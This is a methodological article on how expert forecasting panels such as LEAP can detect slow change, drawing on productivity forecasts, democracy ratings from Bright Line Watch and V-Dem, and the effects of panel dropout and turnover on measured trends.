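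The strength of the evidence may account for part of the disagreement. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Slow change mostly shows up as weak evidence, such as one more survey of office workers. Individual experts could therefore change their estimates sharply from wave to wave while the panel's average moves slowly. In that case, the direction of the average deserves more trust than any one expert's revision.

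### Quiet years

Some steady drift is rational. For example, there might be the same 5% chance every year that a national government hands its budget over to an AI system for the first time. Until that happens, a well-informed expert will answer as follows at the end of each year.

| Year of asking | Chance by the end of 2040 | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 54% | 2045 |
| 2026 | 51% | 2046 |
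| 2030 | 40% | 2050 |
| 2035 | 23% | 2055 |

Each year the probability falls and the expected date moves a year later, although the expert has learned nothing about the rate. This is consistent with the martingale rule. In 2025 she knew there was a 5% chance that her forecast would rise to 100% within a year and a 95% chance that it would fall to 51%, which gives a weighted average of 54%. Augenblick and Rabin describe the opposite case, in which a politician will win unless he commits a gaffe before the election, so his chances rise slightly with each day that passes without one.

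A panel that follows one unresolved question sees only the quiet part of the story. To take out the effect of time, analysts can convert a probability P with n years left into a yearly chance:

yearly chance = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

If the panel's forecast is still 54% in 2030, the implied yearly chance has risen from 5% to 7.4%, so the unchanged forecast hides a substantial revision. Similarly, the experts raised their forecasts in LEAP's Wave 8 even though having nine fewer months before 2040 probably pulled those forecasts down slightly.

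When an event's yearly probability is uncertain, each year without the event is evidence for a lower probability. Suppose an expert in 2025 thinks the yearly probability is equally likely to be 2% or 8%. She should then forecast a 49% chance that the event happens by 2040. If it hasn't happened by 2030, the 2% rate becomes more plausible, and her forecast should fall to 34%. If she accounted only for the shorter time remaining, it would fall to 37%.

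A constant yearly chance of arrival is a poor model for a technology that people expect to arrive through gradual progress. In the 2016 survey, AI researchers gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, and in 2022 that date was 2060. With a constant yearly chance and no other news, the date would have slipped to 2067, so the nearly unchanged date could mean that researchers had become more optimistic. But researchers who never thought it could arrive before 2030 would have learned nothing from its absence in 2022, and their date should have stayed the same.

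Organizers can avoid choosing a model by asking about several target years in the same wave. Suppose a panel in 2025 gives an event a 15% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2030, those answers imply a forecast for 2040 of (50 − 15) / (100 − 15), or 41%. Analysts should measure the panel's revision from 41% rather than 50%.

### How many waves and panelists

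The three tests need different data.

| Test | Does it need outcomes? | Minimum for one question | Result for a slow panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | No | Three waves | Successive revisions go the same way |
| Coibion and Gorodnichenko | Yes | Two waves and the outcome | Outcomes overshoot the revised forecast |
| Augenblick and Rabin | No, but an outcome completes the budget | Two waves, with probabilities or ranges | Usually less movement than the fall in uncertainty |

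These are the minimums for computing a result at all, and a reliable result takes far more. It also matters what one wants to detect. Showing that a panel's average has moved is mostly a matter of having enough panelists. For an 80% chance of detecting a change of d points at the 5% significance level, organizers need about

(2.8 × s / d)²

matched panelists, where s is the standard deviation of their individual changes. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.8 between waves, s is about 12.6. Detecting a change of one point then takes about 1,250 panelists, and a change of two points about 310. Patience is cheaper than recruitment. A drift of one point a year adds up to three points over four yearly waves, and about 140 panelists would be enough to detect that. If people's answers in the first and last waves correlate at only 0.6, the number rises to 280.

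Showing that the drift was *predictable*, and so a sign of slowness, is much harder. Even a perfectly rational panel will move with each year's news. Suppose that such news typically shifts the average by four points a year in either direction, and that slowness adds a steady drift of one point. The number of yearly revisions needed is then

7.84 × (4² + s² / number of panelists) / 1².

That comes to about 150 revisions with 50 panelists, 130 with 250, and 127 with 1,000. More panelists hardly help, because adding panelists doesn't add years of data.

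The correlation between successive revisions is no easier to estimate with yearly waves. If a panel has the quarterly rigidity of 0.55 that Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated, it absorbs most of the news from one yearly wave before the next. Successive yearly revisions would then have a correlation of only about 0.25. Detecting it would take around 125 pairs of revisions, and a question that LEAP asks four times yields two pairs.

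Analysts can pool questions instead. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) recommends this when each event has only a few forecasts, because it makes Nordhaus's test more powerful. With three revisions per question, 44 questions would supply the 130 revisions in the example, but only if the questions were independent. Forecasts about AI tend to move together when an impressive model comes out. If the revisions to any two questions have a correlation of 0.3, 44 questions carry about as much information as three independent ones, and no number of questions would carry more than 3.3 independent ones. Adding questions on unrelated subjects, asked in different years, would provide more information than adding another dozen about AI capabilities.

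Pooling is also necessary for the movement test. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who each received 100 pieces of evidence and moderately underreacted to them. The test detected the underreaction 13% of the time with ten forecasts, 25% with 30 and 63% with 100. AI models that answer the same questions every week could supply long records within a few years, but those records would show how the models update, not how human experts do.

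Organizers could get a quicker answer by asking each panelist what she expects her own forecast to be in a year. A rational expert should expect it, on average, to equal her present forecast. If 200 experts forecast 18% on average but expect to forecast 21% next year, their own answers imply that the panel is lagging, and a single wave is enough to detect it. If the gap between the two answers had a standard deviation of five points across experts, the standard error of the average gap would be only 0.35 points. Shared news couldn't distort the comparison, because everyone gives both answers at the same sitting. The question would miss any slowness that experts don't notice in themselves.

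## The historical record: whether earlier expert panels noticed slow change

No panel on AI has run long enough to show whether its members would notice a slow change. Economists and political scientists have older series of expert judgments, some of which overlap with changes that took years. Judgments about productivity growth are easier to check, because official statistics eventually showed what had happened. The erosion of democracy is more like a gradual loss of human influence to AI, but scholars still disagree about how far it has gone worldwide, and about whether experts detected it or just became stricter in their ratings.

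### Productivity growth in the 1970s and 1990s

Labor productivity is output per hour of work. In the United States, it grew by about 3% a year until the mid-1960s, by about 1.5% in the 1970s and by nearly 3% again from the late 1990s. Output per hour doubles in 23 years at 3% growth and in 47 years at 1.5%. But growth in a single year typically differs from the trend by about as much as the trend shifted between these periods, so one good or bad year is weak evidence that the trend has changed.

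Edge, Laubach and Williams collected the estimates of trend productivity growth that economists published at the time in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (working paper 2004, journal article 2007). Their main source for the 1970s is the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, which put trend growth at 2.8% in 1970, then cut its estimate to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Edge and colleagues conclude that economists needed about five years to appreciate the full size of the slowdown.

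Since 1992, the panel in the Survey of Professional Forecasters has predicted how fast productivity will grow over the next ten years. The ten-year window moves with each forecast, but this matters little here because a forecaster who expects a constant trend would give the same answer for any window. The panel's membership also changed over the years, which a later section covers. The table compares the panel's average forecast with estimates from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and a simple statistical filter, all in percent a year.

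| Early in | Panel | CBO | Filter, data available at the time | Filter, data as revised by 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 1997 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 1998 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 1999 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2000 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2001 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 2004 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

Economists now date the acceleration to the mid-1990s. The panel's forecast again lagged by about five years. It fell until 1997, was still only 0.1 points above its 1995 level in 1999, and then rose by 0.7 points in a year.

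Part of the jump came from a change in measurement. In late 1999, government statisticians revised how they measured output, which raised recorded growth for earlier years. That fall, the survey's organizers asked panelists how the revision affected their long-run growth estimates, and the average answer was an increase of about 0.2 points. The revision may therefore account for a fair share of what looks like a sudden recognition of faster growth.

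### Experts against a line of arithmetic

The filter in the table, known as a Kalman filter, separates a slowly moving trend from yearly noise. Each year it applies one rule:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (latest year's growth − old estimate).

K is the gain, the share of each year's surprise that goes into the trend. If the estimate is 1.3% and productivity then grows by 3.3%, a gain of 0.115 raises the estimate to 1.53%. The best gain depends on how much the trend moves from year to year compared with the noise. If φ is the variance of the trend's yearly changes divided by the variance of the noise, then

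K = (φ / 2) × (√(1 + 4/φ) − 1).

A gain of 0.115 corresponds to a φ of about 0.015, so the trend's typical yearly change is about an eighth the size of the noise. Edge and colleagues took this gain from an earlier study of GDP growth rather than tuning it to imitate forecasters. The filter still turned down and up in the same years as the panel. The gain that matched the panel best was about 0.10.

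After a permanent shift, a filter with this gain covers 1 − 0.885ⁿ of the distance in *n* years, or 46% after five years and 71% after ten. A five-year lag therefore does not prove that the forecasters were careless, since someone applying a sensible rule to such noisy data would have been about as late. Their revisions look predictable in hindsight partly because historians pick episodes in which the trend did shift. In other years, a run of good growth faded, and a forecaster who had quickly revised upward would have been wrong.

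Poor data made the lag worse. The official figure for productivity growth in 1996 was 0.7% in January 1997 and 2.5% two years later. Edge and colleagues argue that economists didn't raise their estimates earlier because the data available through 1998 showed no acceleration. This explains well why the panel's forecast fell in 1997, but better data would not have removed the lag. Even with the revised data, the filter's estimate rises by only 0.1 points between 1995 and 1999, and by 0.2 points by 2000.

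The panel, however, added little to the filter. Its members followed the news about computers and the internet and could have seen reasons for faster growth before it appeared in the statistics, but as a group they hardly changed their forecasts until the statistics changed. The CBO was somewhat quicker, raising its estimate by 0.6 points between 1997 and 1999. The Council of Economic Advisers had also made its first cut in 1974, while the filter was still flat, so experts can sometimes detect a change before the filter does.

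Organizers of an AI panel could run the same comparison by applying a filter to a published series, such as AI-assisted work hours. If the panel's forecasts merely follow the filtered series, the panel isn't detecting anything that the series doesn't already show.

The fast growth ended around 2004, just as the panel's forecast reached 2.6%, the highest in the table. Equitable Growth's *Productivity lost?* describes later work by the economist John Fernald, who found that productivity growth had returned to its slow pace of 1973 to 1995. His estimate of what the economy could produce at full capacity was also far below the CBO's. The fast period lasted only about nine years, so with a five-year lag, forecasters spent more than half of it catching up.

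### Bright Line Watch: a sudden fall and a partial recovery

Bright Line Watch is a group of political scientists who have surveyed their colleagues at US universities since 2017. Respondents rate American democracy from 0, a complete dictatorship, to 100, a perfect democracy. In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024), most of whom belong to the group, report that it invites about 10,000 people and usually gets 500 to 1,000 responses. The invitations always go to the same profession, but different people respond, so the design is somewhere between a panel and a repeated cross-section.

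Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) gives the average ratings up to July 2026, when 568 experts answered.

| Survey | Average rating |
|---|---|
| October 2020 (lowest in Donald Trump's first term) | 61 |
| November 2021 (lowest under Joe Biden) | 66 |
| November 2024 | 67 |
| February 2025 | 55 |
| April 2025 | 53 |
| September 2025 | 54 |
| December 2025–January 2026 | 58 |
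| February–March 2026 | 57 |
| July 2026 | 60 |

Bright Line Watch's average expert rating of the United States fell by 12 points within weeks of the start of Trump's second term. In Michigan Public's *Hundreds of scholars say U.S. is swiftly heading toward authoritarianism* (2025), the group's co-director John Carey called the drop "precipitous." Sampling noise can't explain it, because with 500 answers in each survey and a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 points. For comparison, Bright Line Watch also asks experts to rate other countries, and they recently gave Canada 88, Poland 63 and Mexico 60.

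A change in who answered is a more serious possibility, since alarmed scholars might have been keener to respond in 2025. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues had tested for this in earlier waves, using persistent participant IDs, and found that people who answered often were no more pessimistic than those who answered once or twice. That check predates the 2025 drop, but it makes it less plausible that a change in respondents caused a 12-point drop.

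The fall therefore shows that experts react quickly to dramatic events, as economists also found after recessions and the attacks of September 11, but not that they would notice a slow decline. If American democracy had eroded by half a point a year from 2017 to 2024, ordinary political swings could easily have hidden the total decline of 3.5 points, which is less than the gap between the lowest ratings under Trump's first administration and the lowest under Biden's.

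Respondents also forecast specific events, such as whether a losing candidate will refuse to concede. Their past forecasts were too pessimistic, so Bright Line Watch now also publishes a version corrected for how often earlier events with similar forecast probabilities occurred. The 0–100 rating has no such correction because no outcome shows what the right rating was. Pessimism about future events also does not imply that the ratings are too low. In July 2026, the experts' average rating was eight points above the American public's.

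### How V-Dem aligns thousands of experts

Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, is a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. It relies on about 4,200 country experts, most of them citizens or residents of the countries they rate. Many claims that democracy is declining worldwide are based on their scores.

Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) explain in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that these experts answer narrow questions rather than rating democracy as a whole. They use scales with a written description for each level. For example, they rate how free and fair an election was from 0 to 4. V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index combines five components. Three depend on expert answers and cover freedom of association, freedom of expression and clean elections. The other two are factual and cover the share of adults who may vote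 and whether officials are elected.

Usually five to ten experts answer each question about a country. Two of them may agree about every fact of an election and still give it a 2 and a 3, because one is stricter. V-Dem's statistical model therefore estimates a separate set of cut-off points between levels for each expert, along with the expert's reliability. In simplified form,

expert's answer = situation in the country + expert's leniency + random error.

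Researchers can separate an expert's leniency from the situation being rated only if different experts' ratings overlap. V-Dem gets this overlap partly by having some experts rate several countries. If one person has rated both Kenya and Ghana, her answers make it easier to compare the experts who rated only Kenya with those who rated only Ghana.

V-Dem also uses anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented countries. Suppose a vignette describes an election in which officials intimidated voters in a few districts but counted the votes honestly. Expert A gives it a 2 and expert B a 3. Since both read the same description, the difference comes from how they use the scale, and the model can treat A's 2 for her own country as roughly equal to B's 3 for his.

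These methods correct for lasting differences between experts, but a shift that all experts share is another matter. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, point out that V-Dem's model treats each expert's standards as constant over time. If everyone becomes stricter together, then

change in average score = change in democracy + change in shared bias,

and comparing experts with one another can't separate the two terms, because the shared part cancels out. Knutsen and colleagues concede that the model probably couldn't correct for such a shift. Since 2020, V-Dem has asked new experts who rate recent years to rate selected dates back to 1900 as well, so that they judge the present against a longer history.

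Organizers could detect part of the problem by having experts score the same vignettes again years later. The vignettes would not have changed, so a lower score would reveal a stricter standard. But this would miss another source of bias that Little and Meng describe. Mobile phones, social media and closer press attention may let experts hear about a larger share of abuses, even if the number of abuses stays the same. A vignette gives every expert the same facts, so it can't measure how many facts reach them in real life.

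### Less democracy or stricter experts?

Little and Meng tried to avoid relying on expert judgment by using facts that anyone could check. They reasoned that rulers undermine democracy mainly to stay in power, so if democracy were declining worldwide, ruling parties should be winning more elections. Yet ruling parties have lost at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and winners' vote shares have fallen slightly. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached their term limits 234 times. They tried to evade the limits in 60 cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend. Governments have jailed more journalists since about 2000, but killings of journalists have declined since about 2008.

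Little and Meng combined 12 such indicators into an index. From 2000 to 2020, it generally kept rising slowly while the expert-based indices declined modestly. They suggest that at least part of the gap comes from a change in the experts. Newspapers and academic journals wrote far more about democratic backsliding in the 2010s, a bigger increase than even the decline in expert scores would explain. *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety* (Treisman 2024) describes how this coverage could affect experts' judgment. People more easily recall stories that are vivid and often repeated, and so overestimate how likely such events are.

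An alternative explanation is that rulers have learned to attack democracy in ways that don't show up in election results. Little and Meng reply that subtle methods should still help rulers win. This is reasonable, but if a ruler tilts an election while becoming less popular, the two effects on the vote may cancel out. Little and Meng acknowledge this and say they know of no evidence for it.

Knutsen and colleagues first criticize the index. It gives China a perfect score from 1982 to 2017, including 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, because China had term limits on paper and the few other indicators available for it were equally easy to satisfy. Turkey's best year is 1980, when the army seized power. Data are also missing more often for countries where V-Dem's experts see a decline, so the world average leaves out many of the cases in dispute. These are serious faults in a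 measure of democracy, but they don't refute the simpler finding that ruling parties keep losing elections about as often as before.

They also looked for signs of growing pessimism in V-Dem's own data.

- A general mood should lower scores almost everywhere. Between 2012 and 2022, however, 32 countries declined clearly, 11 improved and more than 100 showed no clear change.
- A shared mood should make countries' scores move together. Yearly changes have not become more alike.
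- Experts who have grown more pessimistic should go back and lower their old scores, which V-Dem allows. Fewer than 1.4% changed any score in 2019 or later, and those who did were not consistently more negative.
- Bias might show up as disagreement between experts. Knutsen and colleagues found no systematic disagreement on a fairly factual question about election boycotts. On the vaguer question of whether elections were free and fair, experts disagreed more about recent years.

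The uneven pattern across countries is the best of this evidence, because a uniform shift in experts' standards can't produce it. But an uneven shift could, if alarming news mainly affects how experts rate ambiguous cases. Knutsen and colleagues find that backsliding is most common in countries with middling scores, where there is more room for interpretation.

The near absence of revised scores is weaker evidence of stable standards than it seems. An expert whose standards drift without her noticing has no reason to correct her earlier scores. If she judges 2015 by her old standard and 2023 by her new one, her scores could show a false decline. Views of the past can change, however. Democrats surveyed in 2024 rated American democracy at 62, but when Bright Line Watch asked the public in July 2026 to look back, Democrats rated the democracy of 2024 at 52.

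### An experiment on the experts' mood

V-Dem's researchers then tested the effect of pessimism directly. For *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom believed that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. A random half answered the question about the world before rating the trend in their own country, and the rest answered in the opposite order. If global pessimism affects local judgments, the experts who answered the global question first should be gloomier about their own country.

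On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase), the reminded group averaged 0.31 and the others 0.35, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experts also rated the trend in their country's restaurants, and the reminder significantly lowered that average, from 0.71 to 0.63. Marquardt and colleagues take this to mean that experts can keep global impressions separate from their field of expertise.

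That conclusion is too confident. The 95% confidence interval for democracy runs from −0.11 to 0.02, so it includes an effect as large as the one for restaurants. The reminder was also mild. Experts on democracy had presumably already heard about the global decline, and would have known about it whichever question came first. Marquardt and colleagues also call for stronger tests.

Marquardt and colleagues also compared the experts' opinions with the scores those experts had given in V-Dem's regular survey. Among experts on the same country, those who were more pessimistic about the world recorded somewhat larger declines. The researchers call the relationship small because replacing the actual, mostly pessimistic group of experts with an equally optimistic one would change the predicted scores by only a few percent of the scale.

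But the decline in question is just as small. On questions about liberal democracy, these experts' scores fell by an average of 0.03 between 2012 and 2023, after rescaling each question to run from 0 to 1. Their average view of the global trend was 0.18, where 0.5 would be neutral, and each full point on that scale went with a difference of 0.09 in the recorded change. If the whole relationship were causal, neutral experts would have recorded a change higher by

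0.09 × (0.5 − 0.18) ≈ 0.03,

which is the entire average decline. The relationship is probably not all causal. An expert who sees her own country deteriorate may conclude that the world is deteriorating too, and the experiment gives some reason to think that influence in the other direction is weak. Still, a bias too small to matter for Hungary or Turkey could be large enough to create or erase a global trend.

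Other comparisons have the same limit. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found that the V-Dem experts in their own survey were no more pessimistic than other political scientists, and that frequent Twitter users were no more pessimistic about the current state of US democracy than people who never used it. These findings are good evidence that V-Dem doesn't recruit alarmists, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out that the whole profession has become more pessimistic.

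Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, took an intermediate approach, using observable indicators to estimate the scores that experts would give. They found no change or at most a modest decline in the average level of democracy. Two of them, John Gerring and Daniel Pemstein, also signed the V-Dem reply, so the sides are closer than their articles' titles suggest. Little and Meng's *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024) notes that everyone in the debate agrees democracy has eroded in at least some countries. The large national declines seem real, but the global average has moved so little that neither side's evidence can show how much of that movement is real.

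### False alarms and outside measurements

Experts can also mistake a halt in progress for a decline. Levitsky and Way (2024) argue in *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* that this happened before the 2010s, when disappointed observers took the end of democracy's expansion for the start of its retreat. People watching AI could make a similar mistake in either direction, for example by reading one slow year of adoption as a reversal.

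Some changes in standards are visible within a series. Little and Meng cite Polity, another long-running democracy index, whose coders lowered the US score from 10 to 8 after the 2016 election and to 5 in 2020. Even the 8 was below the score they had given the country for the period before women could vote. It is hard to defend both scores by the same standard. Organizers can routinely check for such changes by asking experts to rate the same few past years in every wave.

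The political scientist Christopher Fariss went further in a 2014 study of human rights. He argued that monitoring groups had become better at finding abuses, which made governments look worse over time. His statistical model allows the standards of human-rights reports to change over the years, and estimates that change using records less affected by it. Without such records, the model could not distinguish a stricter rating from a worse situation.

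In December 2025, Bright Line Watch added an outside measure to go with its ratings, the U.S. Democracy Threat Index, which is a set of 39 forecasting questions on the prediction platform Metaculus about specific events. By its July 2026 report, 11 of the 37 events it was tracking for 2025–2026 had occurred. Because the questions have criteria written in advance, a general change in mood can't easily alter the count.

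Even so, somebody has to notice the events and decide whether they qualify. Forecasters on Metaculus were giving a 7% chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign when two AI forecasting systems found that a recently retired vice admiral had already filed to run for Congress. Across the index, the human forecasts and the median AI forecasts had a correlation of 0.88 for events in 2027–2028 but only 0.30 for 2025–2026, largely because they disagreed over whether things that had already happened met the criteria.

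Outside measurements can also become unreliable. Knutsen and colleagues give the example of a test for election fraud that looks for suspicious patterns in the digits of reported results. Once researchers publish the test, officials can fake more convincing numbers. A count of corporate decisions approved by a human could have a similar problem. Companies could keep requiring signatures long after managers had stopped reading what they sign, and the count would stay flat while human influence disappeared. Auditors could instead draw a random sample of decisions every year, plant a few obvious errors among them and record how many the managers catch. That would cost more than a survey, but the results could be used to check a panel's judgments about human influence.

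## Participation records: who leaves, who joins and what that does to the trend

Suppose 100 panelists forecast the share of US work hours that AI will assist in 2030. Half say 10% and half say 50%, so the panel averages 30%. Before the next wave, 30 of the people who said 10% drop out, along with 10 of those who said 50%. The remaining 60 give the same answers as before, but the panel's average rises almost seven points, to 36.7%.

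The size of this composition effect depends on how many people leave and how much they differ from those who stay:

stayers' average − full panel's average = share who left × (stayers' average − leavers' average).

In the example, that is 0.4 × (36.7 − 20), or 6.7 points. If only 5% of the panel had left and the gap between leavers and stayers had been the same, the average would have risen by about 0.8 points. Even that rise matters, because a panel on slow change may be trying to detect a movement of one point a year.

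### When dropout creates a false trend

Some panelists leave for reasons unrelated to their views on AI, such as an illness or a new baby. Losing them makes the average less precise but doesn't push it up or down. Dropout creates false trends when it is selective, meaning people with certain opinions are more likely to leave.

In the example, dropout depended on people's first-wave answers, which the organizers have on file. They can see that 60% of the low forecasters left but only 20% of the high forecasters did, and they can correct for the difference.

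Now suppose that the 30 low forecasters who left had changed their minds first. They saw a new model, became convinced that AI would assist 40% of work hours, and took jobs at AI companies that left them no time for surveys. The average opinion of the original 100 people would now be 39%. But the organizers would still have the same 100 answers from the first wave and 60 from the second. No statistical method can distinguish the two cases from those answers alone.

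### LEAP's completion counts

Murphy and colleagues report that expert completions fell by 23% from LEAP's first wave to its second, and by 4% from the second to the third. They also break down the second fall by group. LEAP's Wave 2 report lists how many people in each group answered, so readers can estimate the numbers for Wave 3.

| Group | Completed Wave 2 | Fall to Wave 3 | Completed Wave 3 (calculated) |
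|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 60 | 1.7% | 59 |
| Computer scientists | 63 | 4.7% | 60 |
| Industry | 57 | 5.3% | 54 |
| Policy | 97 | 7.2% | 90 |
| All experts | 277 | 5.1% (calculated) | 263 |
| Superforecasters | 58 | 3.5% | 56 |
| Public | 1,022 | 3.8% | 983 |
| Everyone | 1,357 | 4.1% (calculated) | 1,302 |

The 23% fall is hard to reconcile with the size of the panel. If 277 experts remained after a 23% fall, about 360 must have completed Wave 1, but only 339 experts completed any of the first three surveys. Even if all 339 had completed the first one, the fall to 277 would be 18%. Including superforecasters doesn't resolve the discrepancy. If the 335 people in Wave 2 were what remained after a 23% fall, there would have been about 435 in Wave 1, but the two groups together had at most 399.

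The 23% figure does fit if it covers everyone, including the public. Wave 1 would then have had about 1,762 participants, given the 1,357 in Wave 2, which is just under the roughly 1,800 who ever took part. The 4% also matches the whole panel better than the experts alone. Both percentages therefore probably describe all participants, although the Wave 1 count may instead have included people who answered only part of the survey. If the 23% does cover everyone, expert completions fell by between 8% and 18% after the first wave, and the public's fell by about a quarter.

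These are net figures because experts can join LEAP late, so the number who left may be larger than the fall in completions. Of the 339 experts, 62 did not complete Wave 2 and about 76 did not complete Wave 3. Some of them may have joined late, and others may have skipped one survey and come back.

Policy lost seven people and economics lost one, but differences this small between expert groups could easily be chance. Each group's share of the total weight is fixed, so the remaining policy researchers each count for more in the weighted average. Dropout can still skew that average if those who left had different opinions from others in their own group.

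The Forecasting Research Institute's summaries of Waves 4 and 9 don't include completion counts, but its comparison of Waves 1 and 8 allows an estimate of retention. According to the Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters completed both waves. At most 399 had completed Wave 1, so at least 66% of them also completed Wave 8, nine months later.

If a third of the remaining panelists left every nine months, only about 80 of LEAP's original 399 would remain after three years. That is probably too pessimistic, because the people most likely to leave tend to leave early. But under the assumptions used earlier, detecting a three-point drift over four yearly waves requires about 140 matched panelists, so LEAP has less room for losses than its starting size suggests.

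The organizers also excluded 2 experts and 35 members of the public who averaged less than 15 minutes per survey and fewer than ten words per explanation. Excluding careless answers is sensible, but organizers who apply such a rule in a later wave should also delete the same people's earlier answers so that the exclusions don't create their own composition effect.

### Changing groups without leaving

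LEAP groups experts by the employer they report when they enroll, regardless of how they were recruited. Of the 76 industry experts, 35 came from sources other than the industry list, such as the list of computer scientists or a colleague's recommendation.

People also change jobs after enrolling. Suppose four academics forecast 10, 20, 30 and 40%, and three company researchers forecast 40, 50 and 60%. The group averages are 25 and 50%. The academic who said 40% then joins a company and keeps her forecast. If the organizers reclassify her as a company researcher, the academics' average falls to 20% and the company researchers' to 47.5%. Both groups now seem to expect less from AI, although nobody revised a forecast and all seven people are still on the panel.

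The overall figure can change as well. If the organizers weight the two groups equally, the combined average falls from 37.5% to 33.75%. Equal weighting keeps the average from shifting just because one group loses more people than the other, but it makes the average sensitive to people moving between groups.

Leaving everyone in the group where they started is safer for measuring a trend. After several years, however, many of the "academics" would be working at AI companies, so this grouping would misrepresent what academics currently think. Organizers can avoid the problem by recording the date of every job change and publishing the results by both starting group and current group. They could also check whether people's forecasts change after they join a company, though academics who already expect rapid progress may be more likely to take such jobs.

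Job changes also leave gaps in the answers. Murphy and colleagues mention that several LEAP panelists skip questions on which they have inside information, so those questions lose some of their best-informed forecasts. As more academics move to AI companies, more of them may have to skip questions. A panelist can respond to every survey and still be missing from the trend that interests people most.

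### Turnover among economic forecasters

Engelberg and colleagues documented the problem of changing membership in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. They object to reading trends from the panel's average when analysts don't know what determines who takes part, which is usually the case. If analysts knew that forecasters came and went at random, the average would be noisy but usable.

When newcomers replace leavers, the average changes by

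share replaced × (newcomers' average − leavers' average).

This helps in judging how much turnover could have distorted the survey's productivity forecasts in the 1990s. The average ten-year forecast rose from 1.7 to 2.4% between early 1999 and early 2000. If a fifth of the panel changed in that time, the newcomers' forecasts would have had to be 3.5 percentage points higher than the leavers' to produce the whole rise. That is implausible when the average forecast stayed between 1.4 and 2.6% throughout. Between 1995 and 1999 the panel's forecast rose by only 0.1 points, which newcomers could have produced by being half a point more optimistic than the leavers. Turnover is therefore a weak explanation for the jump but a good one for the small movements before it.

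Other economists have treated turnover as an accuracy problem. Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, studied how to combine individual forecasts when people frequently join and leave. Turnover leaves too many gaps in the data for least squares, a natural way to give the best forecasters more weight, because estimating the weights requires everyone's past errors over the same periods.

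One of their solutions is to keep the simple average and correct its past bias. Analysts fit a line to earlier outcomes,

outcome = a + b × average forecast,

and apply it to the latest average. For example, if b is 1 and outcomes have typically been four points above the panel's average, an average of 18% becomes a forecast of 22%. Capistrán and Timmermann also considered filling in the missing forecasts with statistical estimates, so that analysts could use the usual methods on a complete panel.

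The bias correction is practical because it needs only the panel's average. But it depends on the average relating to future outcomes as it did to past ones, and turnover can change that relationship. If the average rises from 18% to 21% because several low forecasters leave, the corrected forecast rises from 22% to 25% without any new evidence. The method also needs past outcomes, which a panel forecasting 2040 doesn't have. So it may improve a panel's short-term forecasts, but it doesn't remove composition effects from a trend.

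*Discussion of "Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts"* (Zhu, 2010) notes that trimming a panel to get around gaps in participation throws away useful information. The fixed sub-panels that Engelberg and colleagues recommend for producing a single trend line have the same drawback. If 80% of panelists return in each wave and nobody rejoins, only 51% of the original members will have answered all of the first four waves.

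Analysts can keep more of the data by comparing two waves at a time. They calculate the average change from Wave 1 to Wave 2 among people who answered both, do the same for Waves 2 and 3, and add up the changes. Someone who leaves after Wave 2 still contributes to the first comparison, and someone who joins in Wave 2 contributes to the second. However, any bias in the individual steps also adds up. If people who are about to leave always revise less than others, the chained trend will be too steep, and the error will grow every year.

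### Less accurate, less certain or just busy?

A panel could lose its weakest forecasters, its least confident ones or its busiest ones, and each kind of loss would affect the record differently.

If the less accurate people leave, the panel's track record improves without anyone becoming a better forecaster. Suppose 50 panelists typically miss by 6 points and another 50 by 14, for an average error of 10. If half of the weaker group leaves, the average error of those remaining is 8.7. This is survivorship bias, and organizers can avoid it by scoring everyone who made a forecast, whether or not they are still on the panel. A forecast made in 2025 about 2030 doesn't need its author to be present in 2030. (Where the panel's own later opinion settles a question, though, the people who stay also help decide the outcome.)

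Rich and Tracy (2021), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, found systematic differences in accuracy between participants in the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, with predictive ability varying between forecasting environments. Turnover could therefore change that panel's accuracy as well as its predictions. But it doesn't follow that the less accurate participants are the ones who leave, or that the people who did best in calm conditions would be the right ones to keep for a period of upheaval.

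LEAP has some evidence on whether its AI forecasts would shift if inaccurate people left. Murphy and colleagues matched 832 members of the public to their results on 24 short-term questions from an earlier study, on subjects such as temperatures and share prices. They compared the more accurate half with the less accurate half on 68 AI forecasts. The two groups' answers were statistically indistinguishable on half of these forecasts, while the more accurate people expected less progress on 28% and more on 22%.

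So if the less accurate members of the public left, most averages would probably not move much. Less accurate people tended to expect faster progress in drug discovery and driverless taxis but lower investment in AI, so losing them would lower some forecasts and raise others. These correlations were all weak, between −0.2 and 0.27. The comparison doesn't cover experts, and skill at forecasting next month's temperature may have little to do with skill at forecasting AI.

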